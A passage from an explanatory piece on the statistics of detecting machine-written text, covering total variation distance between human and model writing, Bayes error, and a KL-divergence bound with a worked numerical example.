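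The same problem would apply to human writing. Researchers could train a language model on student essays, use it in place of the students, and calculate its TV from a chat model, but this would measure the distance between two models. The TV between real students and the chat model can differ from that value by as much as the TV between the students and the model trained on their essays, which is also unknown. A classifier that separates the students' essays from that model's output shows that this second TV is large, but a classifier's failure to separate them doesn't show that it is small.

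A formula in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) could in principle set a lower limit on the Bayes error of real writing. The paper treats detecting a model's output and identifying its training texts as closely related statistical problems. Its formula uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here for whole texts instead of single tokens:

TV ≤ √(½ × divergence)

A small enough divergence would therefore prove that detection is hard. But calculating it requires the lowest possible perplexity of human writing, which is unknown, and the divergence also grows with length. In the earlier invented example, with a model perplexity of 20 and a lowest possible value of 19, ten independent tokens would give a TV of at most 0.51 and a Bayes error of at least about 25%. From 39 tokens on, the formula gives no useful limit, because TV can never exceed 1 anyway.
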